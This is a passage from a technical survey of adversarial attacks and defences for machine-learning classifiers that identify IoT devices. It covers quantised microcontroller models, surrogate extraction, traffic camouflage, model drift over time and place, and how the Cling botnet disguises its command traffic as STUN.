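where $P$ is the one-off cost of preparation, such as training a surrogate, $g$ is the cost of calculating one perturbation, and $d$ is the cost of applying it. Only $d$ has to fall on the device. The Boundary Attack on Raspberry Pi timings took 4.4 days, but all of that was calculation. IoTGAN has a high $P$ and a low $g$. A universal radio perturbation needs no further calculation once it exists, so its $g$ is zero.

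A perturbation that one device can easily handle can be impractical for another. The office camera passed as a plug after adding 3,089 packets of 60 bytes a minute, which increased its data by 14 per cent. If the sensor that normally sends 100 packets a minute added the same number, it would send 32 times as many, and its battery would soon run down. Limited processing power also restricts attacks that respond to live traffic, because the device must either calculate each change itself or wait for the attacker's server to reply.

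Some classifiers run on the device itself, usually on a microcontroller, a cheap chip that combines a processor and memory. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a radio-jamming detector whose first stage runs on an ESP32-C6 with about 416 kilobytes of working memory. That stage has only 1,362 parameters and takes 9.4 or 16.7 milliseconds per decision, depending on the software that runs it. The paper measured the complete system's computing requirements on a much more powerful graphics processor. *Empowering IoT Security* (2026) describes an intrusion detector that runs on an ESP32, a related chip common in homes and industry.

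### Storing a network in 8 bits

Neural networks normally store each number in 32 bits. Quantisation stores it in fewer, usually 8, which cuts the memory for the parameters to a quarter and lets the chip use fast integer arithmetic. A common scheme replaces a number $x$ with an integer $q$:

$$q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right) + z, \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(q - z)$$

Here $s$ is the step between neighbouring values, $z$ is the integer that stands for zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the value the network uses.

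Rounding inputs to 8 bits can erase a small perturbation or enlarge it. Eight bits give 256 levels, so if they cover the range from 0 to 1, each step is 1/255. The office camera's mean packet size of 900 bytes, scaled to 0.6, falls exactly on level 153, and one step corresponds to 5.9 bytes. If an attacker lowers the mean by 2 bytes, the value rounds back to 153 and the change disappears. If the attacker lowers it by 3 bytes, the value rounds to 152 and the classifier receives a change of 5.9 bytes.

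It also interferes with the search for one. A quantised network's output changes in steps, so, as with a decision tree, its exact gradient is zero or undefined. An attacker who sees the scores can try to estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ selects feature $i$ and $h$ is a small change. If rounding erases $h$, the two scores are equal and the estimate is zero. This is called gradient masking. It can make a network look robust to a particular attack even though inputs that would mislead it still exist.

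### Attacks on 8-bit classifiers

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) ran ten attacks against three image classifiers small enough for microcontrollers. They attacked the 8-bit versions directly where they could, and also tested them with adversarial examples made on the full-precision versions. The table shows the accuracy under attack of a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. Without an attack, its accuracy was 88.3 per cent at full precision and 87.5 per cent at 8 bits.

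| Attack | Full precision | 8-bit, attacked directly | 8-bit, transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (estimates the gradient from scores) | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack, limiting the largest change | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack (a set of four attacks) | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

The 8-bit network seems almost immune to ZOO and Square Attack, but not to examples prepared on the full-precision version, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. DeepFool's examples only just cross a decision boundary, and rounding undoes most of them. The Boundary Attack needs only the final labels, so masking didn't stop it, but it had to change the image about seven times as much overall as at full precision.

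Costa and Pinto conclude that 8-bit networks are generally more robust, which is true against the average attack. But an attacker can choose the best attack, and AutoAttack left the 8-bit network no better than random guessing among ten classes. They also report that the gradients of this network's two versions were perpendicular, which is hard to reconcile with how well AutoAttack's examples transferred.

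Other studies disagree about how much quantisation helps. *TinyML Security* (2024), a survey, cites one study in which quantised networks resisted at least 98 per cent of transferred examples and another that found quantisation a weak defence. *AERIAL* (2026) reported almost no difference between full-precision and 8-bit classifiers of brain signals recorded by scalp electrodes. Under direct attack, their accuracy was 22.8 per cent and about 22.5 per cent respectively. Examples made for either version worked equally well on the other, and the two versions' gradients were nearly parallel. The tests mostly simulated 8-bit arithmetic in a form that lets an attacker calculate gradients, so they avoid the gradient masking that misdirected earlier attacks.

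Rounding probably helps traffic classifiers less than the image results suggest. The FGSM attack on the office camera moved each feature by 0.15, or about 38 rounding steps. Rounding changes a perturbation of that size by a small fraction at most, and a device that adds packets often has to make even larger changes.

### Copying a classifier out of a device

Most attackers don't have the full-precision version of a manufacturer's network. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has physical access to the device for a few hours. A second microcontroller replaces the camera sensor, feeds in 50,000 pictures and reads the labels from an output pin. The attacker trains a surrogate on these labels, and it agreed with the target about five times out of six. PGD examples made on the surrogate cut the accuracy of the target, an 8-bit picture classifier,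 from 85.3 to 38.0 per cent.

The queries took between half an hour and 3.4 hours on three commercial boards. They are part of $P$, so the attacker makes them once and can reuse the surrogate against every device with the same network. Huckelberry and colleagues put the time for the equivalent Square Attack at 9.3 to 67.8 hours. If that time covers all 1,000 test pictures, Square Attack makes about 1,000 queries per picture, and an attacker who needs fewer than 50 altered inputs would make fewer queries with it than with the surrogate. But Square Attack requires the network's scores, which such devices rarely reveal.

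The experiment gave the attacker all 50,000 pictures in the public training set. Someone attacking a commercial product would have to collect similar data. On a second network, which detects whether a picture contains a person, the best version of the attack lowered accuracy by only 12.7 percentage points.

Huckelberry and colleagues argue that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware, but it did almost as much damage to the full-precision image classifier as to the quantised one, lowering its accuracy from 84.8 to 40.2 per cent. ZOO and Square Attack, however, do worse against the 8-bit version than against the full-precision one. These results are better evidence that quantisation hides ordinary weaknesses from some attacks than that it creates new ones.

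### What defences cost on a microcontroller

Adversarial training doesn't change the classifier's size, so the memory, time and energy it needs on the device stay the same. The extra work is done during training, on the manufacturer's computers. Training with five steps of PGD, as Li and Zhang did, requires five extra gradient calculations per example. The trained classifier does lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs. In Costa and Pinto's tests, accuracy fell from 87.5 to 81.8 per cent for the 8-bit image classifier and from 91.0 to 78.5 per cent for the person detector, but by only 1 percentage point for a classifier of coffee plant diseases.

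They also tested two defences that clean the input first. Pixel Defend removes perturbations with a second neural network. This network didn't fit on the microcontrollers they considered, because it has more than 2 million parameters, which would take 2 megabytes even at 8 bits each. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths each pixel with its neighbours. It runs on a microcontroller if the chip has hardware for signal processing or decimal arithmetic. The original version classifies the input with and without squeezing and compares the answers, which roughly doubles the computation.

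The table shows the accuracy of the 8-bit picture classifier with each defence that fits.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 81.8% | 83.0% |
| AutoAttack, transferred | 9.8% | 73.2% | 70.6% |
| C&W, limiting the largest change, transferred | 5.6% | 18.0% | 71.4% |
| GeoDA (uses only labels), direct | 13.0% | 13.0% | 75.0% |

Feature squeezing did better here, but on an easier test. Costa and Pinto made new adversarial examples for the networks with adversarial training, but tested squeezing on examples made for an undefended network. An attacker who knew about the squeezing could look for changes that survive it. The result for GeoDA stayed at 13 per cent, but there was some improvement, because the attack had to change the pictures about two and a half times as much. On the larger coffee-plant pictures, accuracy with squeezing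 was 14.4 per cent under AutoAttack.

Smoothing has no obvious equivalent for most traffic features. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, but adjacent values in a traffic feature vector, such as a packet count and a port number, need not be similar.

Another kind of check measures the chip's power consumption. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) places a small resistor in the power supply and records how the voltage across it varies while the network's last layer runs. An adversarial example produces unusual activity in that layer, so its power trace matches the predicted class's normal pattern less closely. In 318,400 tests on two microcontrollers, using pictures and spoken commands, the check missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms.

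The check adds about 1.64 milliseconds to a classification that takes 0.96 milliseconds. If the chip draws the same power throughout, each decision uses about 2.7 times as much energy. Each trace takes up 10 kilobytes. Sending the trace to another chip for analysis is slower, with a total delay of 13 to 871 milliseconds depending on the connection.

Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knew the detection threshold and kept weakening the perturbation until the check accepted the input. In 500 attempts with each attack method, the perturbation in every accepted input was too weak to mislead the classifier. But this attacker adjusted only the strength of the perturbation. A stronger test would search for inputs that produce both the wrong label and normal activity in the last layer.

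Quantisation may also make backdoors harder to find. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that none of five defences detected a backdoor in an 8-bit network, although the backdoors still worked more than 99 per cent of the time. Four of the five had also failed at full precision, so the paper's evidence for an effect of quantisation comes from one method, Neural Cleanse, which made two detections at full precision and none at 8 bits. A manufacturer can run Neural Cleanse before quantising the network, but a customer who receives only the 8-bit file has no full-precision version to test.

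### Attacks that drain the battery

A battery-powered device lasts for years only because it sleeps most of the time. Suppose a sensor has a 2,000 milliampere-hour battery and draws 0.01 milliamperes asleep and 50 awake. If it wakes for one second every ten minutes, its average current is 0.093 milliamperes and the battery lasts almost two and a half years. An attacker whose requests wake it for one second every minute raises the average to 0.84 milliamperes and cuts the battery life to 99 days.

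This attack doesn't have to mislead a classifier, though it may need to evade one that detects unusual traffic. Other attacks aim to make the classifier itself use more energy or time for each answer, so its answers may stay correct. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) sorts these attacks into the same categories as ordinary adversarial attacks.

An attack that drains the battery by increasing computation needs a classifier whose workload depends on its input. Some processors skip multiplications by zero, so an attacker can increase energy use by crafting inputs or poisoning the network to produce fewer zeros. Some networks stop early once their confidence is high enough, and an attacker can keep it low. A small network that carries out the same operations every time offers little to exploit. The risk is greater when a tiny classifier runs constantly and wakes a larger one whenever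 it detects something suspicious, because an attacker who can cause false alarms can make the larger one run as often as the tiny one.

Measured effects can be modest. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) tested poisoned networks on phone chips. On the newer chip, average power rose 10 to 12 per cent, from 6.3 watts to between 7.0 and 7.1, so the battery drained faster while the network was running. But the poisoned runs also finished 9 to 13 per cent sooner. If every run did the same amount of work, multiplying power by time gives an energy use per task between 4 per cent below and 2 per cent above the normal network's. Phones have much larger batteries and more complex processors than most IoT devices.

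### Padding, delays and dummy packets

A household can disguise its traffic from an eavesdropper with padding, delays and dummy packets, but these use bandwidth or time, and the burden is heaviest for devices that normally send little.

If the sensor with 90-byte packets padded each one to 1,500 bytes, roughly the most that ordinary networks carry, its traffic would grow by a factor of $1500/90 = 16.7$, from 13 to 216 megabytes a day. The office camera's packets already average 900 bytes, so the same rule would multiply its traffic by only 1.67. Baena and colleagues argue that padding every packet to the maximum is impractical for many deployments. They describe a scheme that adds less traffic. It pads heavily while a new device is setting itself up, when its packets are most distinctive, and pads less as the device ages.

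Even full padding leaves an obvious clue, because the camera still sends 1,500 packets a minute and the sensor 100. To match the camera, the sensor would have to add 1,400 dummy packets a minute, which would bring its traffic to 250 times the original. *Classification of Encrypted IoT Traffic Despite Padding and Shaping* (2021) describes this approach, in which every device sends at the same constant rate, as very private but with very high overhead. It also discusses a lower-overhead variant that mixes periods of real traffic with periods of only dummy packets.

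Existing systems give up some privacy to reduce overhead. *I Still See You* (2024) puts typical overhead at about 97 per cent for injecting dummy traffic and 166 per cent for random padding, with one system reaching 199 per cent. It also warns that an eavesdropper may be able to recognise randomly injected activity as fake and work out what the household is really doing.

How much of a sensor's battery padding and dummy packets use depends on where the eavesdropper is. If the eavesdropper watches the internet connection, the home gateway can add them, and the sensor does no extra work. If the eavesdropper is in the street recording the Wi-Fi signal, the sensor has to send them itself. *Random Segmentation* (2023) describes a system for defending against Wi-Fi eavesdroppers that marks dummy packets so that the access point can discard them before they use any internet bandwidth. Anyone who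 can read the mark, such as a rogue access point, can also discard them and recover the original traffic.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025) points out that most methods alter only what the device sends, so an eavesdropper can still infer the device's activity from the server's replies. Padding those replies requires the manufacturer's help or a relay outside the house.

### Camouflage on a budget

To choose a disguise within its budget, the camouflage system that Worae and colleagues presented in September 2026 measures which kind of feature is giving the device away. After each ten-second window, it classifies the traffic with its own surrogate and notes the most likely device, $c$. It then replaces one group of features $g$, such as packet sizes or timing, with values from other recorded traffic. The leakage from that group is the resulting drop in the score:

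$$L_g = \max\left(0,\ p(c \mid x) - \bar{p}(c \mid x_{g \leftarrow r})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original feature vector, $r$ the replacement values and $\bar{p}$ the average score over many replacements. If replacing the packet sizes halves the score and replacing the timings barely changes it, the system should pad or split packets in the next window instead of delaying them. Before choosing, it rules out every change that would exceed the budget, and it leaves the traffic alone if little information is leaking.

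The table shows results for a budget of 10 per cent extra data and 25 milliseconds of delay. The scores are Macro-F1, averaged over five classifiers that each had to distinguish six devices. Lower scores mean more privacy. The last two score columns are for classifiers that the eavesdropper retrained on disguised traffic.

| Dataset | No camouflage | Camouflage | Retrained | Retrained, also using ports, servers and protocols | Extra data |
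|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.917 | 0.796 | 0.925 | 0.918 | 7.5% |
| IoT Sentinel | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.898 | 5.4% |
| UNSW | 0.854 | 0.732 | 0.832 | 0.958 | 4.9% |

The average added delay was less than a millisecond. Doubling both limits lowered the scores of classifiers that had not been retrained to between 0.518 and 0.644, and added 10 to 14 per cent extra data. Both the overhead and the protection are far below those of constant-rate padding. On two of the datasets, the smaller limits barely affected one of the five classifiers, a transformer (a neural network that can relate any packet in a sequence to any other).

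On CIC-IoT-2022, the retrained classifiers did slightly better than the original ones had on undisguised traffic. They were trained on extra days of recordings as well as on disguised traffic, so some of the recovery may come from having more data. New random choices by the same camouflage system didn't restore the protection. An eavesdropper needs correctly labelled examples of disguised traffic, but could get them by buying the same devices and running the same software.

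Retrained classifiers that also used ports, protocols and server details did about as well as they would have without camouflage. Hiding that information requires another tool, such as an encrypted tunnel that carries all the household's traffic to one relay.

An adaptive system that chose a different disguise for each window didn't always do better. On the UNSW dataset, splitting packets on a fixed schedule added about the same overhead on average and left the classifier with lower scores, both before and after retraining, but it broke the bandwidth limit in a quarter of the windows. The adaptive system almost never broke the limit. IoT Sentinel was the only dataset on which it kept a clear advantage after the classifier was retrained.

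Worae and colleagues ran their tests on recorded traffic and measured bandwidth and delay, but not energy use. Repeatedly running a surrogate model would suit a gateway better than a smart plug. But a gateway can't hide a device's own radio transmissions, so running the model there would protect the household only from eavesdroppers beyond the gateway.

### Authentication in five milliseconds

A network that wants to recognise its own devices can ask each one to prove that it holds a secret key. The server sends a fresh random number $n$, and the device replies with a message $m$ and a tag:

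$$t = \mathrm{HMAC}(K,\ n \,\|\, m)$$

HMAC-SHA-256 is a standard function that mixes the key $K$ with the number $n$ and the message and returns a 256-bit tag. The server, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the tags. An attacker without the key can only guess the tag. Replaying a recorded reply doesn't work because the next exchange has a different $n$.

*Adaptive Device Fingerprint-Assisted Authentication for Resource-Constrained IoT Sensor Networks* (Swain, 2026) measured such exchanges on an ESP32 in November 2026. The board took about 4.59 milliseconds per exchange, or less than seven seconds of processing a day at one exchange a minute. All 1,000 tags were correct. By comparison, collecting one timing fingerprint from a Raspberry Pi took more than 13 hours.

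This weakens Feng and Sehatbakhsh's argument that constrained devices often lack the resources for cryptography, at least for chips like the ESP32. Smaller chips may take longer. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) cites a survey that found TLS computationally infeasible for classifiers on microcontrollers. TLS requires more resources than HMAC because it also involves key agreement and encryption. But the finding can't apply to IoT devices in general, because many cameras and hubs already use TLS.

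Swain combines the tag with a fingerprint of the board's timing. The board's start-up time varied by only 0.23 per cent between sessions, but the round-trip time for a message varied by 33 per cent. The experiment used only one board, so it can't show whether other boards have different timings, or how often the system would accept an impostor or reject a genuine device. The evidence so far is stronger for the key than for the fingerprint.

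Where devices can store a key safely, authentication can replace fingerprints for recognising individual units. The forged radio signals and altered timings described in earlier sections would not produce a correct tag. An attacker could still steal the key, or relay the server's number to the genuine device and return its answer. Relaying adds a delay, but it is hard to notice when normal delays already vary by a third.

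Key-based authentication doesn't work for a device that never received a key, which includes most older equipment on a typical network and any gadget an employee has just plugged in. The operator still needs traffic to identify those devices. A device that sends a valid tag can still have malware or a disturbed sensor, so misbehaviour detection remains necessary. Authentication also doesn't protect the household from an eavesdropper, who can count packets without a key.

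## Mixed devices, changing networks and attacks seen in the field

An operator who identifies devices by their traffic has to expect mistakes even when nobody is attacking. The classifier learns how certain devices behaved in one place over a few weeks, and then the devices, their software and their surroundings change.

### How ordinary change causes errors

Pashamokhtari's thesis lists the main causes as software and firmware updates, new settings, different user habits and a different mix of devices on the same network. It analyses more than six million flow records from 12 real homes. Models trained on one home did worse as time passed and when applied to data from other homes.

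A firmware update can cause a classifier to mislabel a device, as an attack can. Suppose new firmware lets the office camera compress its video better, so its mean packet size falls from 900 to 700 bytes and its mean interval rises from 40 to 50 milliseconds. The logistic regression from the FGSM example then computes $z = 1.87 - 1.50 - 0.50 = -0.13$, gives "camera" a probability of 0.47 and labels the device a plug.

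Kolcun and Popescu (2021), in *Revisiting IoT Device Identification*, measured how the accuracy of four published models declined over time, using six months of traffic from a large test network. All four were accurate on data from the training period, but after a couple of weeks their accuracy had fallen by 12 to 21 percentage points on average, and by 40 in the worst case.

Many features describe the network as well as the device. The mean interval between packets, for example, depends on the router and on how busy the connection is. Kostas, Kostas and colleagues (2024), in *GeMID*, found that statistical traffic features reflect the network more than the device. Errors in method can hide this dependence on the network. Kostas and Kostas (2026), in *IoT Device Identification with Machine Learning*, warn about misleading session identifiers. If packets from one connection end up in both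 the training and the test data, a classifier can score well by recognising the connection rather than the device.

### Nine classifiers in two laboratories

Maali, Alrawi and McCann (2025) ran the broadest test of these effects in *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based IoT Device Identification Models for Security Applications*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference. They recorded traffic from 75 devices in a US laboratory and 15 in a British one, with 13 devices common to both. They say they reproduced ten of 14 published classifiers, though their tables list nine.

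They varied four things:

- whether people were using the devices. The idle recordings date from December 2022, when students were away, and the active ones from February 2024, in the British laboratory only;
- the time between training and testing, from one week to a year;
- the country;
- the share of packets the network recorded. Large networks often keep only one packet in 100 or fewer, to save work.

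The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines a classifier's precision and recall for each device over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, while random guessing scores roughly the device's share of the data, or 0.1 with ten equally common devices.

| Classifier and features | Baseline | Idle | Active | After 3 months | After 6 months | US to UK | UK to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
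| Random forest, bytes sent | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Random forest, ports, domains, volume and sleep time | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Boosted trees, flow records with ports and addresses | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Boosted trees, packet and byte counts | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Frequency of domain names | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
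| Four neural networks | 0.67–0.78 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Sampling did even more harm. When the network kept one packet in 100, the two tree-based classifiers that could still run scored about 0.3.

The recordings show where some of the differences come from. An idle Google Home Mini contacted time servers 37 times a day in Britain and 97 times in the US. Across all the idle devices, Maali and colleagues counted 35 internet domains in Britain and 56 in the US. They attribute much of this difference to looser American privacy law but didn't test that explanation. Idle behaviour also varies, since an idle Amazon Echo Show may be displaying a photo slideshow or doing nothing.

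To measure how far a feature has moved, they use the population stability index. The standard formula divides the feature's values into ranges and compares the share of the training data in each range, $p_i$, with the share of the new data, $q_i$:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If a plug sent short packets in 80 per cent of its training windows and now does so in 50 per cent, the index is $0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41$. Maali and colleagues treat values below 0.1 as a negligible shift and values of 0.30 or more as a major one. One TP-Link plug reached 3.09 when they tested the modes separately. An operator can compute the index without labels, so it could serve as a warning that a classifier needs retraining, but it doesn't show whether an update or an attack caused the shift.

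### How far to trust the drops

The paper's main figures are relative reductions in the score, so they aren't directly comparable with Kolcun and Popescu's percentage points. Moving a classifier to the other country reduced its score by 7.5 to 74 per cent, and the passage of time reduced it by up to 85.9 per cent.

Both maxima come from the neural networks, whose results look suspicious. They scored about 0.11, 0.20 and 0.071 in the tests of time, place and sampling, as random guessing would among 9, 5 and 14 equally common devices. They also scored about 0.11 on mixed idle and active traffic, but 0.67 to 0.78 on the baseline data, which the paper also describes as mixed idle and active traffic. Maali and colleagues blame overfitting, but a fault in the reproduction seems at least as likely.

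Without the neural networks, the largest loss is still 71 per cent between countries and 67 per cent over time, so the main conclusion still holds. Some details remain puzzling. For example, one random forest scored 0.86 on mixed traffic but only 0.49 on idle and 0.27 on active traffic, although mixed traffic should not be so much easier to classify than both idle and active traffic.

The decline was also uneven. Both random forests still performed well after three months but had dropped sharply by the sixth. That pattern would fit a few large firmware updates better than steady ageing, but a single series of dates can't show how often such drops happen.

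Choosing better features helped less than the paper suggests. Maali and colleagues built a random forest on ten selected features, then removed them step by step. They say the version with seven features scored above 0.80 in 70 per cent of the scenarios, but their table shows this for three out of ten, with a fourth at exactly 0.80. After six months, none of the versions scored more than 0.28, while the plain random forest that used only the bytes sent scored 0.64.

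Their main advice is to retrain and re-evaluate the classifier every week. The operator would need fresh, correctly labelled traffic each time.

### Attacking a classifier at its best

Most attack experiments train and test the classifier on traffic from the same devices, place and period. This raises its accuracy before the attack and makes the drop look larger. Suppose a classifier is 95 per cent accurate under these conditions, 75 per cent accurate three months later, and 40 per cent accurate when attacked at that later date. Comparing the last figure with the first would attribute a loss of 55 percentage points to the attack, although ageing caused 20 of them. A fair test needs an unattacked score from the same day and network, as the errors from domain shift in the Wi-Fi replay study show.

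Maali and colleagues did not evaluate adversarial robustness, reasoning that testing it may be unnecessary if the classifiers already struggle in a trusted environment. That is sensible for an operator deciding whether to buy a product, but ordinary errors also make an attack harder to notice. If accuracy on a network of 200 devices falls from 95 to 83 per cent, the smallest average loss that Kolcun and Popescu report, the number of wrong labels rises from 10 to 34. The operator can't block every device with an unexpected label, so a disguised camera among them may stay connected.

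Changes in devices and networks also hinder some attackers. A rogue device that copies a weather station from old recordings may fail once the station has new firmware and the operator has retrained the classifier. An attacker would often have to train a surrogate on devices in another building, and that surrogate may be a poor copy of the target, given that tree-based classifiers score only 0.26 to 0.64 when moved between two laboratories. The effect on attack transfer is uncertain, because two classifiers can share weak points even when one of them is inaccurate. The LoRa perturbations of Ma and colleagues still worked after about four months and on devices the attacker had never recorded.

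Packet sampling can also discard the packets an attacker adds. If an attacker adds ten packets in a minute and the network keeps one packet in 100 at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that it keeps none of the ten. A small perturbation that works on a full recording would therefore usually have no effect.

### What each experiment altered

The main experiments also differ in how close they came to a working attack. The table lists them roughly in that order, from those that only changed the numbers given to a classifier to those that sent packets over a live network.

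| Experiment | What the attacker altered | What the attacker knew or controlled | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoTGAN (Hou and colleagues) | Feature vectors from recorded traffic | The administrator's labels and the target's training data | 28 |
| Timing signatures (Garcia and colleagues) | Feature vectors | How the server computes signatures, and its yes-or-no answers | 9, just over 12, and 4 in three systems |
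| Processor timing (Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues) | Recorded measurements | Everything about the classifier | 45 |
| LoRa fingerprints (Ma and colleagues) | Spectrograms at the classifier's input | Everything at first; in the last test, mainly the protocol and how the receiver prepares signals | 20 |
| PCAP-Backdoor (Chathoth and Lee) | Packets inserted into recordings | One device, while the operator collects training data | 9 |
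| *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study* | Nothing in the recorded signals, which it may not have retransmitted | Recordings made while the access point was collecting its training data | 4, plus the attacker's radio |
| Forged Bluetooth signals (Albousayri and Hamdaoui) | Signals sent by radio | Recordings of the victim, without access to the gateway's receiver or classifier | 31 |
| Padded MQTT messages (Ahsan and Liu) | Packets sent between two computers and classified afterwards | Nothing about the detectors | 1 sensor, played by a computer |
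| AdIoTack (Pashamokhtari and colleagues) | Packets on a live network | Everything about the classifier, plus a machine inside the network | 9, of which it could attack 6 |

AdIoTack is the only work covered here in which a classifier classified altered packets in real time on a working network, and it assumes an attacker with full knowledge. IoTGAN and the timing attacks on remote servers assume less knowledge but alter only numerical data, not packets on a network. The attack using forged Bluetooth signals comes closest to combining a weak attacker with a physical test.

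The numbers of devices are also small. Even the 45 Raspberry Pis are fewer than the devices in Maali and colleagues' two laboratories, and an office or hospital may have thousands. More devices would probably help an impostor who needs to resemble just one.

### A botnet that hides among internet calls

Criminals also disguise IoT traffic, but with simpler methods. In autumn 2026, several analysts described Cling, malware that infects routers and video recorders through known security flaws. Nozomi Networks' *A STUNning Disguise* presents it as a botnet (a group of infected devices controlled by one operator) that blends into normal network activity.

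The disguise relies on STUN, a protocol that helps devices behind a home router set up calls and video links. A device asks a public STUN server which address and port it appears to be using, and the server replies. According to The Hacker News' *Realtek Jungle SDK Exploit Attempts Deliver Cling Botnet With STUN-Based C2* (2026), Cling works in four steps:

1. It sends a STUN request to 13 servers about every five seconds.
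2. It records the public ports that the servers report back.
3. It sends each server a registration message containing those ports and a tag for how the device became infected.
4. It waits for packets that carry the operator's commands in a field meant for a transaction number.

The commands can make the device spread the malware, relay other people's traffic or help to flood a target.

Most of the 13 servers are not malicious. eFeSpain (2026), who runs a honeypot (a decoy device that attracts malware), examined them all in *Twelve alibis and a mailbox* and traced 12 to genuine telephone and internet companies. VirusTotal listed 71 files that had contacted the thirteenth, all of them malware. eFeSpain never saw that server issue a command, so the evidence against it is circumstantial. The Hacker News reports that the same server also answered STUN requests abnormally.

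*ClingSTUN Malware Turns Unpatched IoT Devices Into Proxy Nodes* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the security company Fortinet's analysis of what seems to be the same malware. Fortinet is more cautious and treats the way the operator sends commands as unverified. It agrees that the traffic resembles ordinary internet calls.

Cling is evidence that attackers want to disguise their traffic, but not that they use adversarial examples. It imitates a common protocol, which could deceive an analyst, a firewall rule or a classifier. Neither The Hacker News nor Mascellino mentions a learned classifier or suggests that Cling's makers tested it against a particular model.

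A classifier trained on each device's routine might well detect Cling. If every round covers all 13 servers, an infected device sends about 156 requests a minute, and a video recorder that had never used STUN before would stand out. Cling's traffic should be harder to detect on a device that makes calls, such as the Echo Show, which Maali and colleagues saw using STUN's usual port.

A simple rule that flags requests with an all-zero transaction ID might work better than either. STUN requires a random ID in each request, but Cling sends all zeros. The ID has 96 bits, so a correct program would almost never produce that value by chance. A classifier that only counts packets and bytes would not detect the zeros.

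### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Cling fits the argument of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), which contrasts the many powerful algorithms in the research literature with abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics. Cling's operators seem to have put their effort into finding ways to break into devices, as Fortinet's list of the flaws they exploit grew from one to 24.

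Network traffic was not their main subject, as *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) points out, but others have applied their argument to it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons to expect few gradient attacks on intrusion detectors: outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients, the detectors don't answer their queries, and the features constrain one another. It considers the most practical attack to be blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model. The padded MQTT messages are an example.

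Reports of real attacks also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It separates out attacks that would not achieve a real attacker's goal and attacks that academics carried out on production systems without malice. An attack that makes a camera pass for a switch but stops it from sending useful video would belong in the first group.

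Attacks may go unreported because successful evasion raises no alarm, and a company that discovers it has little reason to publish the details. Suppose 100 such attacks have taken place. If each had a 1 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none had. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the probability that none had become public would be close to zero. Nobody knows the real rate. An investigator who found altered packets might not be able to tell whether the attacker had used gradients to choose the changes, because that calculation takes place on the attacker's own computer.

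This reply shows only that the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none exist. It gives no positive reason to think that they do. It is also limited because analysts take IoT malware apart, as they did with Cling, and could find the code that a program would need to pad or delay packets to fool a classifier.

Attackers can also mislead a classifier without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, as QuickFuzz did with timing signatures. AdIoTack's search of decision trees didn't use gradients either, so gradient masking wouldn't stop either attack.

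These papers cover malware and intrusion detectors or machine learning in general, so they do not establish whether anyone has used adversarial examples against a commercial product that identifies IoT devices. Cling is not conclusive either. A captured sample that shaped its packets to get a chosen label from a known product would be much stronger evidence.
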